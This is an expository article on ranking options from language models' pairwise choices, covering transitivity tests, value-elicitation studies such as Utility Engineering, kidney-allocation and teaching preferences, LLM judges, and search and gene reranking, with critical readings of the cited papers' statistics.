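A table with few cycles can still produce a ranking that changes when the experimenter repeats the procedure. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary judges. One draws a random ranking for each run and answers every question accordingly, so its answers never form a cycle within a run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. The other gives the same cyclic answers in every run, so it is inconsistent but stable.

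One study tested three small models on decisions about scarce services. Three datasets came from homelessness services in St. Louis, with records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The models had to choose which of two households was more likely to need help again within two years, even if it received assistance now. A fourth dataset held 500 visits to a hospital emergency department, and the models had to choose which of two patients staff should see first. The prompts allowed ties, and the order of the two cases was random. Because a model's stated decision sometimes contradicted its explanation, a second language model extracted the final choice from each reply.

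Each run covered a random 40 per cent of the pairs and produced a ranking with Rank Centrality. The researchers estimated *ζ* from the triads whose three pairs were all in the sample. They measured stability by Kendall's *τ* between two runs, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
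|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | *ζ* | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.839 |
| | *τ* | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Families | *ζ* | 0.815 | 0.867 | 0.793 |
| | *τ* | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | *ζ* | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.819 |
| | *τ* | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.897 |

In these datasets and for single adults, Llama was the most consistent model within a run and Qwen the most stable between runs. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model by only one of these measures can mislead. Llama's lead is clear throughout the table, but Qwen's only for families. For young people and emergency patients, Qwen leads the next model by about 0.001, and each value of *τ* comes from a single pair of runs.

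The study also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as the list grew. The researchers made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full one, so a random triad from a shorter list is also a random triad from the full list. The average share would therefore stay the same whatever process produced the answers. This means the result does not support the researchers' conclusion that the models' errors depart from the Bradley-Terry pattern, which they based on the fact that the share falls quickly in a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced options.

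The same fact supports their practical advice. An experimenter can estimate *ζ* from a random sample of 30 cases, which needs 435 comparisons, before paying to compare a long list. If *ζ* is high but *τ* is low, more comparisons should help. If *ζ* is low, they recommend distrusting the judgements, although the experimenter could first ask about each pair several times to see how much of the inconsistency is noise.

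### Testing whether a model's choices are transitive

A statistical test asks whether the probabilities behind the answers could be transitive. The most common condition is weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ ½

Weak stochastic transitivity allows errors around one fixed ranking. The mixture model assumes that each answer comes from one of several transitive rankings. Neither condition implies the other. Probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A fit a mixture but violate weak stochastic transitivity. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time, the probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but do not fit a mixture.

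Song and colleagues tested both conditions on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 against an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They presented each pair in both orders, wrote the amounts and chances in six formats, and used ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 choices in total. For each language model, set and format, they calculated how much better or worse each condition predicted the choices than a statistical model that allowed any choice probabilities.

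Of the 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 involved versions that Meta had tuned for conversation or instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from prompts that gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, so the format seems to matter. The base models' good results are harder to interpret, because a model that answered every question by coin flip would satisfy both conditions. The researchers also combined the results from the two option orders before testing, which can hide position bias.

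Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The models compared violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, two at a time, at six levels of severity and in both orders. Each combination of model, severity level and order had its own table, for a total of 60. Each table held 21 probabilities, one for each pair of principles.

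| Condition | Tables that met it |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with every pair decided at 90 per cent or more | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

Only 0.24 per cent of the possible majority patterns for seven options are transitive, so 36 transitive tables are far more than coin flips would produce. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 tables meeting the first condition and six the second. But reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases, and in one case almost completely reversed Grok's ranking. A model that mainly favoured one position would also produce such changes, so some of the 36 transitive tables may reflect the layout of the prompt.

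Averaging each model's 12 tables made four of the five models look transitive under both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tables. If every table fits the mixture model, their average always does, and the average can fit even when none of the tables do, as with Gemini. Passing the test after averaging is therefore much weaker evidence of transitivity than passing it separately in each wording and order.

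Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition, so it is violated more often. It requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. In every combination of model and dataset they tested, Chawla and colleagues found larger departures from it than noise around a single set of scores would explain. Statisticians are still working on tests of the weak condition, as in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026).

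## Ranking what a language model itself prefers

Researchers who study what a language model values usually want a single ranking of outcomes, people or tasks. Most fit a score to each option and sort by it, which gives a transitive ranking even if the model's pairwise choices contain cycles.

### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 23 models' preferences over 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled each prompt ten times.

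The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted scores to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had close scores and few comparisons so far, refitting the scores each time.

The scores come from a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own variance *σ*² as well as a mean *μ*:

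P(X over Y) = Φ((*μ*(X) − *μ*(Y)) / √(*σ*²(X) + *σ*²(Y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and sorting the outcomes by *μ* gives the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues chose this kind of model because real preferences often violate transitivity in some comparisons, and the model can treat these violations as noise.

Because the Thurstone model gives each option its own variance, its ranking can differ from Bradley-Terry's even when there are no cycles. Suppose X beats Y 54 per cent of the time and Z 73 per cent, and Y beats Z 84 per cent. Y has the highest win rate, 65 per cent against 63 for X, so Bradley-Terry puts Y first. The Thurstone model fits the same data with means of 1.2, 1 and 0 for X, Y and Z, and a variance of 3.5 for X and 0.5 for the others. It puts X first, as do Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, because X beats both rivals.

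A plain win rate would not suit these data because the selection procedure mostly compares similarly preferred outcomes, which pulls the win rates of both good and bad outcomes towards one half. Kemeny's rule could ignore pairs that were never compared, but many different rankings might then fit the data equally well.

Mazeika and colleagues drew random triples of outcomes and computed the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, whereas coin flips would give 25 per cent. Its logarithm had a correlation of −0.79 with accuracy on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects. If 1 per cent of all 20.7 million triples were cyclic, there would be about 207,000 cycles, and the coefficient of consistency *ζ* would be 0.96.

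Part of the fall in cycles may come from more decisive answers. The paper describes the measure as the probability of cycles in sampled preferences. If that means one sampled answer per pair, random error alone can produce cycles. The expected share of cyclic triples would then fall from 24 per cent at 60 per cent accuracy to 5 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models gave more decisive answers, with a correlation of 0.80.

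Some of the paper's best-known results use the size of the scores as well as their order. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the scores for saving *N* people in each country, then found the numbers of people at which two countries' scores were equal. On GPT-4o's fitted curves, saving one Japanese life scores the same as saving roughly ten American lives. A ranking could only give a range for this rate. For example, if it placed one Japanese life between five and ten American lives, the rate would be between five and ten.

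The rankings partly match what models do elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranks values by how strongly models express them in chat answers, and reports that this measure predicts behaviour only some of the time.

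### The values dashboard

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar approach to people, companies and countries. It shows the rankings obtained from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The question about people has four wordings, including which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing and whose growing influence it would welcome more. There are three wordings for companies and two for countries.

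The center asks about every pair once in each order, and the model gives a brief reason before it chooses. The center drops refusals, fits a Bradley-Terry model and converts the strengths to the Elo scale. If the language model never refuses, every pair has two answers within each wording, so the ranking for that wording is the order of the win rates.

The model answers each pair twice, once with the options in each order. The margin is 2 if the same option wins both times and 0 if the answers disagree. Because all victories are then the same size, Bradley-Terry gives the same ranking as Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule becomes Slater's, and ranked pairs has to rely on its tie-breaking order. The center publishes the result for every pair, so readers can count the cycles and try other rules themselves.

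### Task preferences in system cards

As part of its work on model welfare, Anthropic tests which tasks its Claude models prefer. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes two tests.

One test varies a single feature of a task, such as its difficulty or harmfulness, and compares each version with the same set of reference tasks. The slope measures how much the win rate changes per unit of the feature. The win rates are comparable because all versions face the same opponents, but the test cannot detect a cycle among the versions because they never face each other. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 had the steepest slopes for difficulty, benefit and generativity, meaning invention rather than retrieval of information. Some preferences are not linear. For example, every model preferred a slightly warm request to an insulting or a flattering one.

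The other test ranks 3,600 tasks with a 50-round Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs entrants with similar records. If each task appears once per round, this takes 90,000 comparisons, or 1.4 per cent of the 6.5 million pairs. Anthropic then fits an Elo rating to each task. As with the 500 outcomes, win rates would be a poor substitute for these ratings, and Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs would leave much of the order undecided.

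Mythos 5's highest-rated tasks included creative worldbuilding, urgent technical problems and reasoning about AI introspection. Its lowest-rated tasks were harmful requests, such as untraceable sabotage and disinformation. A different voting rule is unlikely to swap these two groups, but it could easily reorder tasks within them. The card gives no count of cycles for this test, so it's hard to say how much the finer order depends on the ratings.

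The same card compares several earlier models. Opus 4.8's favourites were mostly debugging, mathematics and technical explanations, while Mythos Preview's included ethical dilemmas and worldbuilding. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, the best predictors of a model's preference for a task were how helpful, harmless and difficult the task was judged to be.

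### Who gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares the simple win rate with Kemeny's rule on the same answers. The researchers asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and was either healthy apart from the kidney or had skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each model answered the full set 30 times, with the pairs in random order and the two patients swapped in half of them. The researchers also compared the results with those of 289 people.

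The main text ranks the profiles by win rate, and an appendix adds Kemeny's ranking. The two printed rankings are identical for six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They differ for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. The appendix's summary lists Gemini 1.5 Pro among the exceptions instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which contradicts the printed rankings.

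In the table, Y and O stand for young and old, R and F for rare and frequent drinkers, and H and C for healthy and cancer. The table shows only places three to six because both rules put YRH and YRC at the top and OFH and OFC at the bottom for all three models.

| Model | Order by win rate (per cent) | Kemeny's order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ORH 60, YFH 53, ORC 46, YFC 41 | ORH, ORC, YFH, YFC |
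| Gemini 2.5 Pro | YFH 60, ORH 58, YFC 42, ORC 41 | YFH, YFC, ORH, ORC |
| Gemma 3 27B | ORH 61, YFH 59, ORC 40, YFC 39 | YFH, ORH, YFC, ORC |

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kemeny's rule puts every rare drinker above every frequent drinker, so drinking takes strict priority over age. Ranking by win rate instead suggests a trade-off, with a young, healthy patient who drinks heavily ranked above an old patient with cancer who rarely drinks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kemeny's rule gives age strict priority over drinking, while win rate again suggests a trade-off.

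For Gemma 3 27B, whether age or drinking habits take priority depends on the ranking method. Between patients of equal health, ranking by win rate places the old rare drinker above the young frequent drinker, while Kemeny's rule does the opposite. The paper's commentary reverses these results, but its table of win rates supports the printed rankings.

These differences can arise without a cycle, because a ranking by win rate can contradict majorities that are transitive, as the altered four-option example showed. Kemeny's rule never puts an option directly above one that beats it, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have chosen YFC over ORH at least half the time, even though ORH's overall win rate was 16 points higher. If a model's majorities contain no cycle or tie, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule return the same order as Kemeny's.

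The choice of rule also affects which models seem to share human priorities. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro match the human ranking exactly when their priorities are ranked by win rate. If the models' priorities are ranked by Kemeny's rule instead and the human ranking stays the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer matches it, but Gemma 3 27B does.

Gemma's results are weak evidence for either order. Each profile took part in 210 comparisons, so the leads of 2 and 1 percentage points amount to about four and two answers. When the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, from 1 to 0, the win rate itself put YFC above ORC and tied YFH with ORH. An experimenter could reasonably report both pairs as undecided.

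### Evidence of coherence: preferences about teaching

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) reports one of the lowest rates of cycles for any model. He developed 48 principles of good teaching with a panel of experts and wrote three scenarios for each: one following the principle, one neutral and one contradicting it. He asked GPT-5.1, in German, to compare every pair of the 144 scenarios, five times in each order. Of 10,000 random triples, 22 were cyclic, so he describes the preferences as 99.78 per cent transitive.

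At this rate, the full set of 487,344 triples would contain about 1,070 cycles. Autenrieth compares his result with the 75 per cent expected from random answers, but that figure assumes no ties. With ten random answers per pair, many pairs would split five to five. If only strict cycles count as violations, random answers would score 89 per cent.

The mix of scenarios also makes cycles rarer. Suppose a model always preferred good teaching to neutral and neutral to bad, but chose between scenarios of the same type by the majority of ten coin flips. Cycles could then occur only among three scenarios of the same type, which make up 11 per cent of triples, and the model would score about 98.9 per cent. GPT-5.1 had about a fifth as many cycles as this hypothetical model, so it did discriminate within the types, but its score is less remarkable than the comparison with 75 per cent suggests.

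Autenrieth ranked the scenarios with the same Thurstone model as Mazeika and colleagues. Automatic adaptation for visually impaired learners came first, and portraying Western culture as superior came last. The scores correctly predicted 9,554 of the 10,296 pairwise results. A ranking by Slater's rule would by definition contradict no more majorities than this one does. The two rankings would probably differ mainly in how they order scenarios with similar scores, since the highest and lowest scores are more than 16 units apart.

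### Evidence against coherence: value ladders

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, tests whether a model's preferences stay consistent when an outcome gets better or worse. The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to greater happiness than a person has ever felt. After people and GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, 100 remained.

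The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. A model that prefers each step to the one below it should choose higher steps over the same fixed statement at least as often as lower ones. The researchers counted a series of seven win rates as coherent only if the rate never fell from one step to the next one up. On average, 59.5 per cent of the series met this standard. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

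An illustrated version of *Incoherent Values?* shows how GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared ten minutes of human happiness with saving one alligator from death. The model chose the human happiness less often when the person would be happy than when they would be only mildly happy. Its preference for happiness also fell when the happiness went from matching the person's best moment to exceeding it.

Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer usually helped. The table gives the percentage of series that never fell.

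| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle size did best in both conditions. The researchers conclude that coherence does not simply grow with scale, contrary to *Utility Engineering*. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, may itself make preferences more coherent.

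### Why the two tests disagree

Autenrieth's figure of 99.78 per cent is a share of triples, while the 59.5 per cent from Ajayi and colleagues is a share of whole series. Each series contains 21 triples, each made up of two steps and the fixed statement, and a single bad triple makes the series fail. If every failed series had just one bad triple, only 1.9 per cent of the triples would be bad. That is still several times GPT-5.1's rate, although the models and outcomes also differ.

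The ladder test also counts violations that are not cycles. Suppose a model prefers step 4 to step 3, but chooses step 3 over the fixed statement 90 per cent of the time and step 4 over it only 80 per cent of the time. The series fails the test, but step 4 still beats the statement, so the majorities are transitive. A cycle arises only if the win rate falls from above 50 per cent to below it. Given that the model prefers higher steps in direct comparisons, the test in effect checks strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter condition that Chawla and colleagues found violated in all their data.

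A model can pass by ignoring the differences between steps. If it always chooses the fixed statement, the win rate is 0 at every step, so it never falls. This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model with reasoning on, even though a test for an upward trend was significant in only 58 per cent of its series, the lowest share of all. The breakdown by topic is also uncertain. Ajayi and colleagues attribute the low scores for religion and personal freedom to disagreement in the training data, but only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion and three concern personal freedom.

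Still, the ladders can reveal a problem that random triples may miss, because most random triples contain outcomes of very different value, which are easy to order. The ladder test concentrates on small improvements, where the right order is known in advance. Ranked pairs keeps the steps in order if the direct comparisons between them are nearly unanimous, because it accepts those comparisons early. Ranking by win rate against the fixed statements alone would place a step below the previous one whenever its win rate falls.

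### Why researchers usually fit scores

Dickerson and colleagues mention that some Condorcet-consistent rules are computationally intractable, which is a practical reason to avoid them. This matters for 500 outcomes or 3,600 tasks, but a computer can check all 40,320 rankings of their eight patients almost instantly.

Researchers usually compute scores for short lists too. *Do LLMs have stable preferences?* computes ratings for just twelve tasks from choices by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models' ratings had the same signs but sometimes very different sizes, a difference that a ranking cannot show. An experimenter who needs both ratings and a ranking could publish the ratings and run Kemeny's rule on the same answers, which takes less than a second for twelve tasks.

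## Ranking answers and systems with language models as judges

Developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to decide which of two answers is better, because human judges are slow and expensive. The options being ranked are either the answers or the systems that wrote them. An experimenter can often check the resulting ranking against an outside standard, such as people's votes or the correct solution to a problem, but no such standard exists for a model's own values.

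### Rankings against a single baseline

AlpacaEval, a widely used test of how well systems follow instructions, compares every system with one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the systems by their win rates against it. Ranking by score always gives a transitive order, but the order can depend on the baseline. Suppose the options in the four-option example are systems, and a judge compared each pair on 21 instructions. The table counts the baseline as winning half of its comparisons with itself.

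| Baseline | Votes won against the baseline | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | D 14, A 10.5, B 10, C 5 | DABC |
| B | A 11, B 10.5, D 9, C 8 | ABDC |
| C | A 16, B 13, C 10.5, D 6 | ABCD |
| D | C 15, B 12, D 10.5, A 7 | CBDA |

A comes first when B or C is the baseline and last when D is. Different baselines can give different rankings even without a cycle. In the altered version of the example, which has no cycles, A beats every other option, but B comes first when D is the baseline because B beats D by 3 and A beats D by only 1.

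*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for 20 systems. GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair on every AlpacaEval instruction, twice in each order, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then ranked the systems 20 times, using each system in turn as the baseline. Only 20 per cent of the systems kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave 61 per cent of the systems the same place.

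The judge's preferences formed cycles on 4 per cent of individual instructions when the three systems compared were of clearly different strength, and on 8 per cent when they were of similar strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions in both cases, close to the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. Both models date from 2023, so current judges may well be more consistent.

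Position bias accounts for many of these cycles. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96 per cent of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, but it produced some cycles even where order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 systems. Unless some pairs tied, the Copeland, Kemeny, Schulze and ranked-pairs rules would all have produced the same ranking. The choice of baseline still affected the ranking because the margins of victory varied. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4o only 68 per cent. The two therefore tie when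 GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is.

Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every system meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. Because all pairs are compared on the same instructions, this ranks systems by average win rate, as Borda's rule would. They tested the method against the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena, and also applied a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. They report that, with this correction, the round robin raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent and the Kendall correlation from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent. The table converts the Kendall correlations into the number of pairs, out of 190, that the judge's ranking and the human ranking put in opposite orders.

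| | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for length | 35 | 30 |
| Correction for length | 17 | 13 |

Adding opponents through the round robin reduced the disagreement by four or five pairs, while correcting the judge's known length bias reduced it by 17 or 18.

A full round robin of 20 systems needs 190 pairings, ten times as many as comparing each system with a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues also tried a smaller tournament that matches each new system with opponents of similar estimated strength. A new system on a leaderboard of 20 then needs five opponents instead of 19. The resulting rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full round robin.

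### Agreement with people

Xu and colleagues applied only Bradley-Terry to the full tournament. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) applied five rules to one set of judgements. They used summaries of 30 articles by the same eight systems, taken from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Four LLM judges compared every pair of summaries of each article three times each for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three comparisons cannot be split evenly between the two orders in which a pair can be shown, so position bias may have affected the results.

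Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 33 and 67 per cent of the articles had at least one cycle of three summaries. For coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a 1 per cent rate gives more than one cycle for every two articles. Some articles had far more cycles than average. On one of them, Mistral-Small-3.1's answers about coherence formed 17 cycles, more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average.

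Gupta and Kumar then compared the rankings with the human ratings. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs of systems each ranking put in the wrong order, calculated from the paper's Kendall correlations. Kemeny's and Slater's rules rank by finding the exact minimum feedback arc set.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Mistral-Small-3.1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 6 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
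| Bradley-Terry | 6 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Copeland | 6 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Schulze | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Minimum feedback arc set | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |

The last two rules got one fewer pair wrong than the others with Llama as the judge and one more wrong with GPT-4o mini. Changing the judge changed the number of wrong pairs by up to nine. With Mistral-Small-3.1, every rule got 13 pairs wrong, while a random order would get 14 wrong on average.

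With eight systems and one criterion, a difference of one pair is weak evidence for or against any rule. Judging by the figures, the researchers seem to have ranked the systems only once per judge, over all 30 articles. If so, pooling may have removed many of the cycles before any rule was applied, as it did for Xu and colleagues. Gupta and Kumar conclude that cycles are more useful for identifying articles on which a judge is unreliable than for repairing the overall ranking.

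### Fit to the judge's own results

Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from resolving cycles, but they used a different measure. They tested CloseSort, their fast method for approximating Kemeny's ranking with log-odds as weights, on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Ten LLM judges had already scored the answers of 63 systems. They divided the systems into nine groups of seven with similar scores, and 200 questions into 40 blocks of five. Each combination of judge, group and block gave one table of pairwise results, 3,600 in total.

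The judges scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score won the comparison. Each question therefore acts as a transitive ballot, and cycles arise only when five questions are pooled, as in Condorcet's paradox. Pooling produced cycles in 1,249 of the tables, or 35 per cent.

Liu and colleagues measured how far each ranking fell short of the exact Kemeny ranking. Their normalised regret is twice the additional weight of pairwise results that a ranking contradicts compared with the Kemeny ranking, divided by the total weight of all the pairwise results. In tables with cycles, it averaged 0.055 for CloseSort, 44 per cent less than the 0.099 for Borda's rule. The next table halves the regret to show the additional weight as a share of the total.

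| Method | Additional weight contradicted, tables with cycles |
|---|---|
| CloseSort | 2.8% |
| Copeland | 3.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | 4.4% |
| Rank Centrality | 4.6% |
| Schulze | 4.8% |
| Borda | 4.9% |

In tables without cycles, Copeland's and Schulze's rules did better than CloseSort, as expected, because both return the exact Kemeny ranking when there are no cycles or ties. Over all 3,600 tables, Copeland's rule was slightly ahead. With only seven systems, an experimenter could compute the Kemeny ranking directly, even when there are cycles.

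These results are compatible with those of Gupta and Kumar, who measured agreement with people rather than fit to the judge's own results. The judge's choices are a ranking rule's only evidence of what people think, so if the judge prefers long answers, the ranking that best fits its choices will favour long answers too. Liu and colleagues also measured fit on the same five questions used to produce each ranking. A ranking can fit five questions well partly by fitting their random variation, and it may then predict the judge's results on other questions no better than Borda's ranking.

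### Combining several judges

Some evidence suggests that removing cycles can improve results by an outside standard. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PGED, which adds up the preferences of several judges and then removes the cycles. Like Kemeny's rule, it aims to discard as little total weight as possible, but it uses a fast approximation. It then ranks the options by how many others each one beats, either directly or through a chain of the remaining victories.

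*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that when GPT-4o compared ten answers to the same question, its preferences contained a cycle for 64 per cent of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 38 per cent of the mathematics problems in MATH. In the main test, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question from five benchmarks, and three much smaller models chose the best one.

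| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B without selection | 51.29 |
| Answer with the most pairwise votes | 53.73 |
| PGED without removing cycles | 54.87 |
| PGED | 56.05 |

Removing cycles improved the score on all five benchmarks. Answers on four of them, including HumanEval and MATH, are either right or wrong, so higher scores there mean more correct answers, not just closer agreement with the judges. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, removing cycles raised the average score from 53.07 to 55.02.

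The comparison may still overstate the value of removing cycles. Options that share a cycle all beat one another through chains, so they tie under PGED's count, and PGED breaks ties by an arbitrary fixed order. If the version that kept the cycles used the same count, its choice between the leading answers was often arbitrary. The method that counts pairwise votes is a fairer comparison because it resembles Borda's rule. PGED scored 2.3 points higher than that method, but the version that kept the cycles also scored 1.1 points higher, so part of PGED's advantage must come from something other than removing cycles.

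In a second test, four larger judges ranked 30 systems. Removing cycles raised the average rank correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking from 70.7 to 72.5 per cent. AlpacaEval's ranking also comes from an LLM judge, so this increase is only indirect evidence of better agreement with people.

Hu and colleagues also prove that their approach is very likely to recover the true preferences if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that each judge is right about each pair more than half the time and that the judges' errors are independent. Errors are not independent when judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and adding more judges with the same bias would not correct it.

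### Reordering search results

Search engines often retrieve a hundred documents by matching keywords and then use a language model to put the most relevant ones first. Comparing all 4,950 pairs takes a lot of compute, so many systems use a sorting algorithm that needs far fewer comparisons. These algorithms assume that the comparisons are transitive.

In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models' pairwise judgments are intransitive. They asked seven models to compare every pair of 100 passages in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two answers disagreed. Of the 161,700 triples, the average number that formed a strict cycle ranged from 10 with Llama-3-70B to 105 with Flan-T5-XXL. Triples in which ties broke transitivity were far more common, with averages between about 4,100 and 9,600.

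These inconsistencies made the result depend on the starting order. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps them if necessary, did worse when it started from the reverse of the keyword ranking. On a 100-point measure of the relevance of the top ten passages, GPT-4's score fell from 72 to 68 and Llama-3-8B's from 65 to 42. Heapsort, another sorting algorithm, lost at most about 3 points. Since strict cycles were so rare, ties were probably the main cause of this dependence on the starting order. Rules such as Borda's and Kemeny's do not use a starting order, but they normally need the full table of comparisons. Zeng and colleagues instead combine the rankings from several sorting algorithms or models.

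*BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) avoids most of the comparisons in another way. Its algorithm shows the model ten documents at a time and extracts all 45 pairwise results from the model's answer. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, it ranks X above Z without comparing them directly. Documents that share a cycle go into the same tier. The algorithm stops once it has determined how the current top ten compare with all the other documents.

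Agrawal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 14 datasets with five models. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, it averaged 56.9 on the same relevance measure and used about 42,000 tokens per query. A sorting method based on pairwise comparisons scored 57.0 but used 324,000 tokens. The keyword ranking alone scored 41.1.

Cycles were rare here too. With GPT-4.1, the 100 documents formed an average of 94 tiers across 43 queries. Showing the model 20 documents at a time reduced the average to 85, and the results were usually slightly worse. Keyword scores varied about 40 per cent less among documents in the same cycle than among neighbouring documents outside it. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence that documents in a cycle are hard to separate.

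However, the algorithm probably misses many cycles. It usually stops after about 14 rounds, which reveal at most 630 of the 4,950 pairwise results, and it never checks most of the results it infers. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that a single wrong answer could turn a long chain into a cycle and merge many documents into one tier, though they saw little sign of this.

### Ranked pairs in medical diagnosis

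*LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses ranked pairs to find the gene responsible for a patient's rare disease. An existing program first selects 100 candidate genes. Claude Sonnet 4 then ranks them ten times, and ranked pairs combines the ten rankings. If a ranking omits some genes, the researchers add them at the end in the program's original order. Each of the ten is then a complete transitive ranking, like a ballot in an election.

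The researchers tested the system on three groups of patients with known diagnoses. It ranked the correct gene first in about 78 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for Exomiser, an established program, and 12 to 15 per cent for a language model without a preselected list. Combining ten rankings also did better than a single ranking on average at every list length tested between 10 and 500 genes.

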